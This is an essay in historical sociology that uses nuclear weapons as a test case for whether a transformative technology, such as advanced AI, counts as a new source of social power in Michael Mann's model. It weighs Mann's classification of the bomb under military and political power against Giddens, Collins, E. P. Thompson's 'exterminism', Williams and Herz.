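# Nuclear weapons as a test case for classifying a transformative technology among sources of power

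## What is a source of social power, and how does a technology differ from one?

In the sociologist Michael Mann's theory, a source of social power is a basic kind of organised network through which people get others to act. Mann based his four-volume history of power, which runs from the Neolithic to 2011, on four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. The list is usually called the IEMP model, after their initials.

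No technology appears on Mann's list. He drew it up during the Cold War, with the nuclear arms race in mind, and still placed nuclear arsenals within military and political power instead of giving them their own entry. People now ask whether advanced AI, meaning the most capable general AI models of the day and the agents built on them, should have its own entry. Answering that question for either technology requires knowing what qualifies something for the list, and a very large effect on the world is not enough.

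### What Mann means by power

In *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann defines power as the capacity to make other people do what they would otherwise not do. He calls power authoritative when it works by command, as when an officer gives an order and soldiers knowingly obey. Much power is instead what Mann calls diffused, meaning that it involves no command. For example, a tenant who cannot afford the rent in a rising market has to move, and may come to see the pressure as a fact of nature.

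Mann also distinguishes distributive power, which some people hold over others, from collective power, which people gain jointly, over nature or over third parties, by cooperating. Most relationships contain both. For example, workers and employers fight over wages, but they also need each other to keep the factory running. Collective power grew enormously in the twentieth century. As evidence, Mann notes that the world fed almost 7 billion people in 2010, up from 1.6 billion in 1900, and that the average person lived twice as long.

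In *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power* (2012), which adapts Mann's scheme, G. William Domhoff counts technological resources, organisation and morale among the ingredients of collective power. But a rise in collective power does not determine who rules, because an invention can make everybody more productive and leave the same people in charge.

### The four sources

Ideological power rests on the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, and on the limits of knowledge. Nobody can prove that a god exists or that a socialist future will work, so people who offer a convincing account can win followers, above all in a crisis, when the old beliefs no longer seem to explain events. The medieval Catholic Church had this kind of power in a Europe full of rival kings, barons, towns, guilds and monasteries. In the first volume of *The sources of social power*, Mann (1986) argues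 that common membership of Christendom gave these rivals a minimum of shared rules, more through ritual than through doctrine, and kept their competition from turning into a war of all against all.

Economic power comes from organising how people extract, transform, distribute and consume the produce of nature. In industrial capitalism, the main modern example, a few people own most of the productive resources, most of the rest sell their labour, and trade connects factories to customers on other continents. Economic power changes slowly and cumulatively. It also reaches further into daily routine than the other sources do, since most people spend about a third of the day at work.

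Mann had more trouble defining military power. In 1986 he called it the social organisation of physical force in the form of concentrated coercion. In a preface added in 2012, he decided that "coercion" was too weak a word, because an employer who threatens dismissal and a bishop who cows priests into silence both coerce without doing anything military. His revised definition is the social organisation of concentrated lethal violence, which covers guerrillas, terrorists and criminal gangs as well as armies. European colonial expansion is an example. After centuries of fighting one another, European forces had learned to concentrate their firepower, first with cannon on ships and later with handguns and artillery on land, and they could beat Asian armies many times their size.

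Political power is the centralised regulation of a territory, and in Mann's usage only states have it. It works through law, courts, assemblies and ministries, mostly by routine, and it stops at the border. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) describes how little of it European states once had. Even the strongest states of the twelfth century absorbed less than 2 per cent of what their economies produced, though Mann admits this is a guess because nobody can measure it. They could not tax regularly, and they raised armies of 10,000 to 20,000 men, sometimes for only 30 days. Their successors gained regular taxes, permanent officials and exclusive control of lawmaking. Many sociologists would treat military power as part of political power, and Mann knew he was breaking with orthodoxy when he separated them.

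### Networks of people

Each source consists of people organised in a particular way. Mann (2006), in *The sources of social power revisited*, contrasts this with the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's treatment of forms of power as resources that individuals hold. Mann focuses on the networks, which have properties that no single member has. Domhoff, on the website Who Rules America, stresses that the theory does not derive from psychological assumptions, so it does not require a view about which human motives matter most. Mann calls the sources organisational means to whatever goals people have.

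In the *Introduction* to a 2006 book of essays on Mann, Ralph Schroeder concludes that ideological beliefs have no effect outside a network or organisation. The same is true of weapons, since a warehouse of rifles gives nobody power until some group can guard it, supply ammunition and command the people who carry the rifles.

The networks also have different shapes. In an example from the 1984 article, General Motors rules the assembly of cars, not the territory around Detroit, and it tries to extend that function wherever it is profitable. Religions spread along lines of communication and across state borders. Armies have usually been able to punish people far beyond the area their rulers could administer day to day. Because the boundaries of these networks rarely coincide, Mann distrusts the word "society", which suggests a single unit with a single boundary.

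A network earns its place on the list by being partly independent of the others. Mann puts this most clearly in the 2012 preface, where he remarks that when one source changes, most of the explanation lies in that source's own earlier condition. A historian explaining Luther's theology looks first at disputes inside the Catholic Church, and one explaining the Industrial Revolution looks first at the farming economy that preceded it. Armies, states and scientists also enter the explanation, but later and usually indirectly, for example through an iron industry that happened to make cannon. Mann's remark is about explaining change rather than deciding what belongs on the list, but it suggests a rough test for any new candidate, which is whether it has an organisation of its own with a history that can be told mainly without reference to the other sources.

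Institutions seldom draw on only one source of power. In *Globalizations*, the fourth volume, Mann (2012) calls the four sources ideal types, or simplified models that never occur in pure form. He says that in practice they congeal around large institutions such as capitalism, the nation-state and empires. The British East India Company traded for profit and had an army. The Soviet state ran the economy and the government as one apparatus. People can also turn one kind of power into another. Domhoff cites the political influence of the rich in the United States and the Iranian revolution of 1979, in which religious power generated military power. He compares power to energy in physics, which changes form and has no form more basic than the others.

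It is therefore normal in this scheme for an entry to fall under two headings. Mann classifies nearly every large institution he describes this way, including nuclear arsenals, which he treats as both military and political.

### Techniques of power

The distinction between a source and a technique is clearest in Mann's 1984 article, in which he asked whether states have any power of their own. Marxists and liberals had claimed that the state is only a place where classes or interest groups fight, and militarists that it is only physical force. Mann began by separating two meanings of the phrase "the power of the state".

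Despotic power is what rulers can do without routine negotiation with the groups they rule. Infrastructural power is a state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he wished with any subject, but he had difficulty reaching one who lived out of sight. Today's capitalist democracies have much infrastructural power but little despotic power. Their governments can tax wages at source and enforce a decision almost anywhere in the country within the day, but a leader could not have rivals killed without staging a coup.

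Infrastructural power depends on tools, and Mann lists the main ones: a division of labour among the state's own activities, literacy, coinage along with weights and measures, and faster ways of moving messages, people and goods. Writing let officials send fixed messages across a territory and store legal obligations. Coins let people trade under the state's guarantee of value. Roads, ships and the telegraph shortened the time between a ruler's order and its execution. States with better versions of these tools penetrated their societies more deeply. Mann calls that pretty obvious, then makes the less obvious point that "none of these techniques is specific to the state."

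Literacy is his main example. Scribes in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamian cities used the first picture-signs to record possessions and debts to the community. The script was simplified into syllabic cuneiform but stayed inside the bureaucracy, where it supported the courts and communications of the Akkadian empire and its successors in the third and second millennia BC. Peasant traders, village priests and loosely federated trading peoples such as the Arameans, the Phoenicians and the Greeks pioneered the use of alphabetic script and parchment, which became common around the beginning of the first millennium BC. These groups grew strong enough to rival the despotic empires, which had lost control of their own invention and now found it working against them. Before this change, an observer could reasonably have called writing an instrument of despotic rule.

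In Mann's account, coinage goes through the same cycle, belonging first to the state and then passing into private hands through the state's own agents. Statistics, his modern example, began as information about the affairs of states and became a standard tool of large corporations. Techniques also move from private business to the state. The authoritarian Soviet state used systems of communication, surveillance and accounting that resembled ones pioneered by capitalist firms in the West. Mann concludes that there is "virtually no technique which belongs necessarily to the state", or to the groups outside it.

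Mann uses the qualifier "virtually" when he extends the pattern to logistical inventions in general, and his cases are ways of recording, paying, counting and moving things. People can copy an alphabet once they have seen it. A weapon that takes a large industrial programme to build is a harder case, and Mann's 1984 argument does not show that it must spread in the same way.

Mann counts political power as a source of social power even though the state has no technique of its own. He sorts techniques into three types, military, economic and ideological, and holds that the state uses all of them and adds no fourth. The state is distinguished by its form of organisation, in which authority radiates from a centre and covers a bounded territory. Companies, churches and armies are not organised this way, and they could not do the state's job unless they reorganised themselves into something like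 a state. Political power is therefore a source because of how the state is organised, while writing, which strengthened governments, merchants and priests in turn, is only a technique. Mann's terms are not fully consistent. In 1984 he uses "means" as another word for techniques, but in the third volume he calls the sources themselves "organizational means", so only the adjective separates the two concepts.

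Mann does not list even much larger inventions as separate sources of social power. The 2012 preface to his first volume groups fossil fuel power with literacy and coinage, as an innovation that extended collective power and that people almost never give up once they have adopted it. Coal and steam supplied the energy for the Industrial Revolution, but Mann treats them as part of his explanation of the rise of capitalism.

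Mann also does not count science as a separate source of power. In the third volume he grants that it has changed the material world spectacularly, and he describes it as creating great techniques of power, usually in the service of others, with nuclear power as his example. He observes that scientists rarely try to make anyone obey them. He concedes that this makes science an awkward fit and complicates his model. Schroeder, in the *Introduction* to a later collection on Mann, still faults him for not treating science and technology as a separate source.

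### The bomb as a test

Nuclear weapons are about as hard a test of this classification as any technology could be. Writing took many centuries to alter the balance between empires and their rivals, whereas a nuclear war could destroy the states that fought it within a day. If the size of a technology's effect were enough to justify adding a new source of power to the list, nuclear weapons should have justified it. Mann knew what the weapons could do and still classified them under his existing sources. His decision is a precedent for classifying other technologies with extreme effects, and readers can check his reasons against decades of experience with the weapons.

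Mann drew up his list of four sources of power partly in response to nuclear weapons, so the list's fit with them is weaker evidence than it would be if he had not had them in mind. He recalls that many of his friends on the left saw the nuclear arms race as a product of the struggle between capitalism and communism, while he thought it had more in common with earlier rivalries between great powers. Thinking about this led him to separate military from political power, which gave him four sources.

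## Why does Mann treat nuclear weapons as military and political power?

Mann seems never to have asked in print whether nuclear weapons might be a fifth source of power. Between 1987 and 2023, he wrote about them in an essay on militarism, an article on the nation-state, the last volume of his history and a study of war. He always discussed them as something armies and governments have. Readers have to piece together his reasons from those remarks and his definitions.

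Mann comes closest to answering this question when he rejects Schroeder's view that science is a separate source of power. He replies that the scientists who invented nuclear power remained subordinate to the holders of economic, political and military power. This addresses only the scientists' own position, and leaves open whether the weapon they built could be the basis of a new kind of power for somebody else.

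### What Mann wrote about the bomb

In 1987 Mann defined militarism broadly, as a set of attitudes and practices that treat war and preparing for war as normal and desirable, so even a civilian strategist or a television viewer can be a militarist. He divided modern warfare between the leading powers into three phases. The first was limited war, which European states fought between about 1648 and 1914. Rulers sent armies on fairly short campaigns for gains they could estimate beforehand. Britain, for example, fought the Seven Years War largely to take over French colonies, and paid Prussia to keep the French busy in Europe. The second phase, citizen war, drew in whole populations, and Schroeder identifies it with the two world wars. The third is nuclear war. Mann thought that elements of all three coexisted uneasily in the 1980s.

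Mann treats the bomb as a stage in the history of warfare and the people who plan for its use as another kind of militarist. He found three kinds of militarism in the Cold War. Soviet citizens had a militarised socialism, and Western citizens watched war as they might watch a sport. The elites of both blocs shared what he called "deterrence-science militarism", which treated deterrence (threatening an enemy to prevent an attack) as a matter for expert calculation.

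Mann traced this habit back to the limited wars. Staff colleges had taught officers to plan war as a rational instrument of policy, and the Prussian theorist Clausewitz had adapted the idea to industrial states by arguing that they won by mobilising their resources and concentrating them against the enemy's army. By the Second World War, planners were also targeting civilians and global communications routes. Nuclear strategy shifted the emphasis again, but Mann saw an unbroken tradition from Clausewitz to the Pentagon's war-gamers.

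That continuity matters for the classification because Mann looks first to the past of a source of power to explain how it changes, and nuclear strategy grew out of military planning. This argument fits the officers who drew up target lists better than it fits deterrence theory, much of which came from civilian economists and mathematicians.

In a 1997 article, Mann listed "post-nuclear geopolitics" among four supposed threats to the nation-state. The worry fits his account of how states grew, which Schroeder summarises as saying that states were mainly occupied with war and relations with other states until the French Revolution. A weapon that made war between great powers too dangerous would remove much of the activity that had built states. But Mann did not think the nation-state was finished. He later told Jerónimo (2013), in *Empires, globalizations, and historical sociology*, that its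 golden age had lasted from around 1950 to the present, which is almost exactly the nuclear age.

Mann made larger claims for nuclear weapons in his fourth volume. Peace between states spread suddenly across most of the world after 1945. In *Global crisis*, Mann (2013) names the nuclear threat as the main cause among several, because it made war between the greatest powers completely irrational. He compares military power, which had reached the limits of the earth, to a "lethal boomerang" that came back at its makers. As a result, civilian functions now far outweigh military ones in most states, and the European Union combines a huge economy with very little military strength, which Mann considers unprecedented.

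In the volume's final chapter, *Conclusion*, Mann (2013) gives the bomb less credit, attributing a decline in "usable military power" jointly to the bomb and the easing of the Cold War as the Soviet Union stagnated. The word "usable" matters because nuclear arsenals grew enormously over much of the period in which great powers were losing opportunities to fight one another. The two chapters differ on how much the bomb contributed, but in both Mann describes its effect as a change in military power that then altered states.

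Mann's comments in one interview are harder to reconcile with the classification. In *Власть в XXI столетии* (Mann and Hall, 2017), the Russian edition of a book of interviews first published in English in 2011, he agrees that nuclear weapons changed the nature of war. He adds that they were the first sociologically significant thing about globalisation, most of which merely spreads familiar structures such as classes and states over more of the planet. He says we need other theories when human activity fills the world and then rebounds on human society.

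Mann did not add a new source of power to account for this boomerang, though it seems to invite one. His other example of a boomerang is climate change, which he blames in the fourth volume on capitalism, states and ordinary citizens, none of which required a new source either. In the 2013 interview, he told Jerónimo that none of the four sources is decisive in the last instance, "unless military or economic power relations destroyed the world". Nuclear war is the obvious way for military power to destroy the world, so Mann was apparently prepared to attribute even that to military power.

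Mann's treatment of nuclear weapons as political power is clearest in a late article, *Wars, Rulers, Rationality* (Mann, 2023). He argues there, under the heading of political power, that a handful of rulers and advisers have nearly always made the decision to go to war, in democracies as much as in dictatorships. His extreme case, which has not happened, is an American president launching missiles that could destroy the world, and he notes that Putin or Xi could do the same. He gives legislatures little weight because over the past century Congress has usually ratified decisions that presidents had already made.

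On this account, decisions about war were already concentrated in a few hands before the bomb, and the bomb made the consequences far worse. It may also have removed the safeguard of learning from experience. Mann finds that rulers in Latin America became more careful after their countries fought bad wars, but he doubts that humanity could survive learning about nuclear war the same way.

### Reconstructing the argument

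These texts support an argument that Mann never set out himself, and he might not have accepted every step of it:

1. A source of social power is a network of people, not a device.
2. What a nuclear weapon gives its owner is lethal violence, or the threat of it.
3. Armed forces of a familiar kind keep the weapon and would deliver it.
4. Heads of state or government decide whether to use it.
5. Nuclear arsenals therefore belong to military and political power, and the list needs no new entry.

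The premise about networks has the firmest support in Mann's writing. In *Response to the critics*, Mann (2016) repeats that each of the four sources of power generates its own networks of interaction and has its own logic of development. A missile in a silo has neither, but the premise would exclude any device from being a source of power, however powerful the device, so we learn nothing specific to nuclear weapons from it alone. It is more informative to ask whether the bomb created a new network whose members owed their influence to the weapon and not to an army or a government.

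Weapons scientists and deterrence theorists are the best candidates. Both groups had specialised knowledge that governments wanted, and if Mann is right about the elites of the two blocs, the theorists' way of thinking even crossed the Iron Curtain. But neither group could make anyone obey it. Mann observes that research institutions can barely mobilise social movements, and says that Schroeder accepts this. A physicist who disagreed with the president about the bomb could resign or join a protest, but the president would still control the arsenal. The protest movements did mobilise large numbers of people, but by persuasion, which Mann's scheme counts as ideological power.

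The premise about lethal violence needs qualification, because no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Instead, states have used their arsenals to make threats. Threats are an old part of military power, and Mann notes that the Inca could usually obtain submission without fighting. But if an Inca ruler's threat failed, he could send in his army and expect to gain by it. A government that carried out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would expect devastating retaliation, which is why Mann tells Hall that using the weapon can never be rational.

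Nuclear deterrence between two armed states still depends on military power, because the threat would be worthless without the capacity to kill. The relationship is strange, though, since each side relies on a threat that it would be mad to carry out, and one could argue that this is new enough to deserve its own name.

 The premise describes the weapon well, and the relationship between two owners of it rather less well.

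The premise about armed forces fits the historical record. An American bomber crew dropped the first atomic bomb, in a campaign that had already burned dozens of Japanese cities with conventional weapons. The Soviet Union later put its long-range missiles under a separate service, the Strategic Rocket Forces, but it had ranks, bases and a chain of command like any other service.

The technology does not guarantee this arrangement. The two nightmares Mann describes in the conversation with Hall are a leader so devoted to an ideology that he ignores every other consideration, and the theft of a weapon by a group such as al-Qaeda. Terrorists with a stolen bomb would have military power in Mann's sense because of what the weapon does, but they would not have political power, which he reserves for states. Whether nuclear weapons are also a form of political power therefore depends on who owns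 them.

The premise about heads of state is the weakest as it stands. Presidents also decide on railways and vaccines, and nobody concludes that a vaccine is political power. If political power is the centralised regulation of a territory, a nuclear arsenal adds little to it, because a government cannot use warheads to collect taxes or enforce a court's judgment. Mann and Hall discuss a similar limit on American armed force in general. Mann thinks the United States can destroy a regime but lacks the political and ideological power to build another.

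Mann's idea of geopolitics gives the premise a better foundation. As Schroeder explains, Mann's political power includes relations between states. Mann told Jerónimo that geopolitics lies between political and military power, extending the first in matters of peace and the second in matters of war. In peacetime a nuclear arsenal is largely an instrument of diplomacy, which governments bargain over and sign treaties about, but in a war it would be used to kill. The same warheads can therefore count as both political and military power, whoever has the authority to launch them.

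Launch authority matters for power inside the state. Mann holds that the rulers of modern democracies have little despotic power, but a president who could start a nuclear war without negotiating with anyone would be a clear exception. The word "despotic" fits the case Mann describes in his 2023 example, although he does not use it there.

The conclusion goes slightly further than the four premises, which, if true, show that nuclear arsenals fall under military and political power but not that these two headings cover everything important about them. Mann himself mentioned economic power holders among those whom nuclear science served, although "nuclear power" in that passage may include reactors. One decent reason to leave economic power out of the classification of the weapons is that companies that help build warheads work for a government and cannot sell them to the highest bidder. Mann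 also told Hall that the threat of nuclear war, unlike the Cold War as a whole, had nothing to do with the competition between capitalism and socialism, because a war would have crushed both.

The ability to end civilisation, which no army had before the nuclear age, is harder to classify. Mann's remark about destroying the world suggests that he saw it as military power taken to its limit. A critic could reply that so large a difference of degree amounts to a difference of kind, and the premises don't refute this. In Mann's favour, people organised themselves around the bomb in armies and states, as they had around earlier weapons.

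### Are military and political power really separate?

The reconstructed argument assumes that military and political power are separate, which many sociologists deny. Max Weber defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly of legitimate force, and on that definition an army is part of what makes something a state. Gianfranco Poggi, one of the critics to whom Mann replied in 2006, defended the older list of three sources, in which political power already includes the control of organised violence. If Poggi is right, nuclear weapons fall under political power alone, but they are still not a separate source of power.

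The nuclear arms race prompted Mann to separate military power from political power. In *Power, States, and Wars*, he told Adereth (2022) that his involvement in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a British protest movement, persuaded him. That explains why he had the idea, but the case for it has to come from history, and Mann gives many examples. Medieval European kings could not predict which levies would turn up when they went to war. The Roman Republic's wars strengthened its generals, who eventually overthrew it. In Africa, soldiers carried out 17 successful coups between 2000 and 2020.

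Some rulers have feared their own officers so much that they weakened their own defences. Shah Muhammad II of Khwarazm, in Central Asia and Persia, for example, split his massive army into detachments in different cities, and Chinggis Khan destroyed them one by one. Mann sees a contradiction between military and political power in such cases. It is hard to see why the shah would have taken that risk if his army had been merely an arm of his government.

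Mann has also tried to separate military from political power by definition. He told Jerónimo that rules govern political coercion, while military violence has few or no institutional rules. *The rule of war*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, objects that modern armed forces are highly bureaucratic and that law now shapes much of what they do. It argues that even irregular fighters follow codes of some kind.

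Nuclear forces show the problem with using rules to distinguish military from political power even better than the post's examples do. Infantry improvise under fire, but governments do not want anyone improvising with a nuclear missile, so the officers in charge of one follow strict procedures. Judged by its rules, a missile base in peacetime looks more like political power than military power. Mann could answer that the rules cover storage and command, and that little of this order would survive a nuclear war. That answer makes his definition work for wartime, but nuclear forces have only been on standby since 1945. The distinction would be safer if it rested on armies and governments being different organisations rather than on how many rules each follows.

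The sociologist Malešević (2016) argues more broadly, in *Nationalism and military power in the twentieth century and beyond*, that Mann's strict separation leads to "explanatory blind alleys". He would rather study long-term processes that run through both armies and states. The most relevant here is the bureaucratisation of coercion, by which large organisations have become steadily better at controlling and using force. He also rejects Mann's view that military power is weakening around the world, and expects coercive power and war to grow as the dominant organisations grow stronger.

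Mann's approach suits the origins of the bomb, since building one in the 1940s took a very capable bureaucracy. It is less useful for understanding the relationship between the soldiers who keep the weapons and the civilians who command them. Mann accepts that the four sources of power are often entwined, but maintains that none can be reduced to another. A nuclear arsenal illustrates both points. A launch order joins military and political power closely, because the officers who receive it are supposed to carry it out, not make policy. But this works only while soldiers obey civilians, and the history of coups shows that soldiers sometimes stop obeying.

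Soldiers and civilians may also want different things. Hall pointed out to Mann that Colin Powell, a former general, was more cautious about war than the civilian intellectuals around George W. Bush. Mann answered with cases in which soldiers were more reckless than civilians, such as the Japanese officers who drew their country into war in China and the Pacific. Both kinds of disagreement are easier to understand if the two groups belong to different organisations with their own habits and interests.

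In 2006, Schroeder called Mann's separation of military from political power contentious, but expected the mass mobilisation of the world wars and the deterrence-science militarism of the Cold War to partly vindicate it. Mann's fourth volume, published several years later, partly supports that expectation. In Mann's account, military power became less usable after 1945 while the nation-state entered its golden age, which is unsurprising if the two sources of power have separate logics.

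Poggi's side can reply that military power is a part of political power and can shrink while the whole grows, since a state that fights less may be doing more of its other work. Malešević could dispute that military power has declined, because a government with hundreds of warheads has more capacity for violence than any nineteenth-century empire had, even if it rarely has a sensible occasion to use it. Schroeder's prediction therefore holds only if Mann is right that military power has declined when its owners can no longer use it against their main rivals.

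## Did other scholars see the bomb as a new kind of power?

Other scholars of the nuclear age made more dramatic claims for the bomb than Mann did. Some argued that it changed the units that hold power, for example by making states too small to protect anybody. But a change in who holds power is not a new kind of power, and only a new kind would give Mann a reason to lengthen his list.

Gunpowder shows that a weapon can change political units without adding a new kind of power. Cannon helped kings knock down their barons' castles, and large kingdoms became safer places than small lordships. The kings still ruled through military and political power, but they now had more of it.

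### Giddens and Collins

The sociologist Anthony Giddens drew up a list similar to Mann's. In *The Nation-State and Violence* (1985), he names four "institutional clusterings" that mark the modern world: surveillance, capitalist enterprise, industrial production and centralised control of the means of violence. He uses "surveillance" to mean collecting information about people and supervising what they do, which covers much of what Mann calls political power. Giddens holds that none of the four reduces wholly to another.

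His account places the bomb at the intersection of industry and violence. He writes that nobody could have foreseen the thermonuclear age, but that the trends that led to it were well under way in the nineteenth century, as war became industrial. On this view, the hydrogen bomb is a late product of the same industrialization of war that produced the machine gun.

Giddens could have added a new entry to his list more easily than Mann could. His list describes only modern societies, so a new entry would not have to apply to ancient Mesopotamia. He was also willing to separate industrial production from capitalism, while Mann keeps both under economic power. And he was writing when nuclear weapons were a public issue. *Von der »Entzauberung des Staates« zur »Wiederkehr des Leviathan«?* (1992), a German article on his work, places the book amid the European peace movement's campaign against new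 NATO missiles. He still gave the bomb no cluster of its own, nor did he create a general category for artefacts, which Risto Heiskala has since proposed adding to Mann's list.

Giddens also distinguishes the scope of a ruler's control, or how much of people's activity it covers, from its intensity, or how severe the sanctions behind it are. This resembles Mann's distinction between infrastructural and despotic power. It also helps explain why the bomb fits so easily under violence, since a nuclear arsenal gives its owner control that is extremely intense but has almost no scope.

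The political scientist John Mueller stresses continuity even more than Giddens does. In *Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, he points out that the Second World War killed some 50 million people, and argues that nuclear weapons mostly "compound and dramatize" a military reality that was already appalling by 1945. His point about the scale of the killing is fair, but he overlooks its speed. The Second World War lasted six years, which gave governments time to surrender, evacuate cities or change their plans.

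Randall Collins, an American sociologist, has a theory that one might expect the bomb to upset, because it explains how states gain and lose territory. Collins (2010), in *Geopolitical Conditions of Internationalism, Human Rights, and World Law*, sets out three principles:

- States with more people and wealth tend to expand at the expense of states with less.
- States with enemies on few frontiers tend to expand at the expense of states with enemies all around them.
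- The further a state extends its control from home, the more it spends on transport, until it can no longer match its enemies on the spot.

Growth through the first two takes centuries, by Collins's estimate, whereas an overextended empire can fall apart in a few years.

Collins treats the nuclear arms race as an expense in this theory. He lists it with Eastern Europe and Northeast Asia among the commitments that overstretched the Soviet Union, which had to extend its forces in every direction at once. When Gorbachev tried to reduce those commitments, he gave up Eastern Europe, and the revolts that followed eventually broke up the Soviet Union. Collins reports that he used his principles to predict the strains in 1980. He treats advanced weapons in general as a way of turning economic resources into military power, and his main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which did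 not involve nuclear weapons.

In *Geopolitics in an Era of Internationalism* (2002), Collins also argues against the general claim that a new era needs a new theory. He says a theory connects one set of facts to another, so the facts can change while the connection holds. If a state loses its wealth and then its territory, the theory has worked. Collins was writing about the attacks of 11 September 2001, but his argument applies equally well to the bomb.

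The bomb may still have changed one of the connections in Collins's theory. Collins expects that once a few large states have absorbed the rest, they will fight immensely destructive "showdown wars", such as the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War. The United States and the Soviet Union looked likely to fight the next one, but the Soviet Union collapsed without such a war. If fear of nuclear war prevented it, the theory needs an extra condition about when large states dare to fight. That would be a substantial amendment, but it would still concern the use of military power. The principles about territory may need less revision, because missiles can easily cross an ocean but cannot occupy territory.

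### Thompson's exterminism

The historian E. P. Thompson posed the most serious challenge to the older categories. He was a campaigner in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which had also influenced Mann. In December 1979 NATO decided to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. In response, Thompson (1980) told his fellow Marxists in *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization* that they had no adequate concept for what was happening.

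Shaw helps explain the gap in *Global Society and International Relations*. He observes that Western Marxism flourished in the one decade between 1940 and 1990 when fear of global war was not a dominant concern, and that even Marxist critics thought Marxism's theory of the state neglected relations between states. Thompson caricatured Marxists as blaming the arms race on imperialism and dismissing the bomb as a mere thing, which could not be a historical agent.

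Thompson answered them with a line from Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. Marx meant, roughly, that each way of producing goods brings its own ruling class. Thompson asked what kind of society comes with factories that produce the means of exterminating people, and called his answer exterminism.

Thompson argued that the bomb is one component of a weapons system, and that producing, operating and maintaining the weapons takes a whole social system. The people in that system have their own hierarchies of command, rules of secrecy and privileged access to money and skills. Many are civilians, including scientists, academics and civil servants, who work under something close to military discipline. This argument directly challenges Mann's classification. Mann looks for networks of people, and Thompson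 claimed that one had grown up around the bomb that was far larger than the small circles of physicists and deterrence theorists.

Thompson also thought this network followed its own logic. He counted 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons in the two superpowers' arsenals in 1960 and 14,200 in 1979, and he expected about 24,000 by 1985 even if both sides kept to SALT II, their latest arms limitation agreement. He thought weapons research ran on its own long timetable, which crises sped up but quiet periods did not stop, whereas the usual explanation for the buildup was that each side was reacting to the other. In 1980, laboratories were already working on weapons for the year 2000.

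Thompson's best example is Britain's Chevaline programme, a £1,000 million modernisation of the warheads on Polaris missiles that began in the early 1970s. Edward Heath's Conservative government authorised it, Harold Wilson's Labour government inherited it, and James Callaghan's Labour government continued it in secret. A startled Parliament learned of it only in January 1980, under a new Conservative government. Thompson adds that one motive was to give the large scientific establishment at Aldermaston, where Britain designs its warheads, something to do.

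Arms control did not interrupt the process either. American strategists accepted limits on missile numbers in 1972 because they knew they could put several warheads on each missile. By 1975 the Soviet Union had developed the same technology.

Thompson thought that American arms companies made matters worse, but profit, the cause a Marxist might have expected him to blame, could not explain the Soviet Union, which had no such companies and whose arsenal had grown steadily since the mid-1960s. He compared the Soviet Union to a badly run university where the engineering department has too much power, choosing the vice-chancellor, packing the committees and taking most of the research money. He believed that the priorities of the weapons-makers had spread so far in both countries that each superpower had become a military-industrial complex, rather than a state with one inside it.

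This claim about the units that hold power may be exaggerated. Thompson himself put military spending at 6 to 8 per cent of the world's output, which was more than double the level before either world war but left over nine-tenths for everything else. He replied that the weapons sector's influence was out of proportion to its size, and cited research spending. The American budget for 1981 allotted $1.5 billion to research on the MX missile alone, more than the combined research budgets of the departments of labour, education and transportation and several other agencies. This is good evidence that weapons distorted American science, but weaker evidence that they had taken over American society.

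Thompson expected the network to take even the decision to go to war away from politicians. A missile could travel between the hemispheres in about ten minutes, so he thought a small group of military technicians would probably have to act before a president could. He cited the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American naval commanders, following standing procedures, forced Soviet submarines to surface without President Kennedy's knowledge.

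Mann, by contrast, thinks that rulers and a few advisers decide on war. The submarine episode shows that officers can take enormous risks that their president has not chosen, so Thompson found a weakness in that view. But the officers belonged to a navy and were following its rules. Mann's separation of military from political power already allows for soldiers and rulers to act at odds with each other, so it needs no extra category for this case.

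Thompson used "exterminism" to mean certain characteristics of a society, expressed in its economy, polity and ideology, that push it towards the extermination of multitudes. He thought it had its institutional base in the weapons system and spread outwards from there. He compared it to militarism and imperialism, which have appeared in societies with quite different economies. He wrote that he had certainly not discovered an "exterminist" mode of production, which for a Marxist would have been a new basis of society, ranking with feudalism or capitalism.

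In Mann's terms, exterminism draws on all four sources of power at once. Thompson names the economic, political and ideological sources, and the weapons system supplies the military one. In his disclaimer, Thompson therefore concedes most of what Mann would want, even though he seems to point to a new kind of society in the sentence about the mills.

Raymond Williams, a literary critic and socialist who sympathised with the campaign, questioned the sentence about the mills. He wanted to know who had created the missile factories before asking what they give us. Williams accepted that much of the basic physics came from people who had no bomb in mind. But turning that physics into a weapon, and then into a whole technology, took deliberate choices and a great deal of money. The governments that made those choices were fighting a total war, feared that the enemy might get there first, and were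 already bombing cities full of civilians. The atomic bomb let them do this more completely, and its radiation had lasting effects.

Williams argued that high explosives and bombing planes had industrialised massacre, and that guided missiles had in effect automated it. Because missiles can also carry chemical and biological weapons, he thought the change extended beyond nuclear weapons. Much like Giddens, he also saw it as part of the longer history of warfare.

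Williams's reply is convincing about how nuclear weapons began, but Thompson had anticipated part of it. Thompson agreed that somebody chose every addition to the arsenals, and asked where those choices came from. A government that sets up a laboratory for a good reason in 1945 may find thirty years later that the laboratory's managers are telling it which weapons it needs. Chevaline looks like a case of this. Williams's point about the original decision does not explain why three prime ministers kept the programme going.

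Only this account of institutional momentum holds up from Thompson's case. That momentum did not amount to a separate source of power, because the weapons-makers never became independent of the state. Thompson himself remarked that the state was always the customer.

His stronger claim, that the drive towards war was becoming irreversible, has held up badly. He expected a collision within two decades, though he said he hoped somebody would refute him. Instead, in 1987, the superpowers agreed to scrap the missiles that had provoked his essay, and they later made deep cuts in their arsenals. Thompson meant his prediction partly as a call to action, and he could fairly have credited the peace movements with some of the change. But when the rulers of both superpowers wanted fewer weapons, the people who made the weapons could not prevent the cuts.

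### The bomb and the territorial state

Thompson thought nuclear weapons had captured the state, whereas the political scientist John Herz thought they had made it useless for its main purpose, protection. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), Herz wrote that the meaning and function of the sovereign nation-state, the "basic protective unit" of international politics, had become doubtful. *The territorial trap*, a later critique of how scholars think about territory, treats his article as the classic text on whether the territorial state is obsolete.

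Herz started from the belief that a state's legal authority rests on its ability to keep other powers out (Stirk, 2005, *John H. Herz*). Frontiers and armies formed a "hard shell" behind which the ruler could pacify and govern the country. Herz credited the idea to the philosopher Leibniz, who had defined a sovereign as someone who could constrain his subjects but could not be constrained himself except by war. On this view, a territory too small to defend could not support a sovereign.

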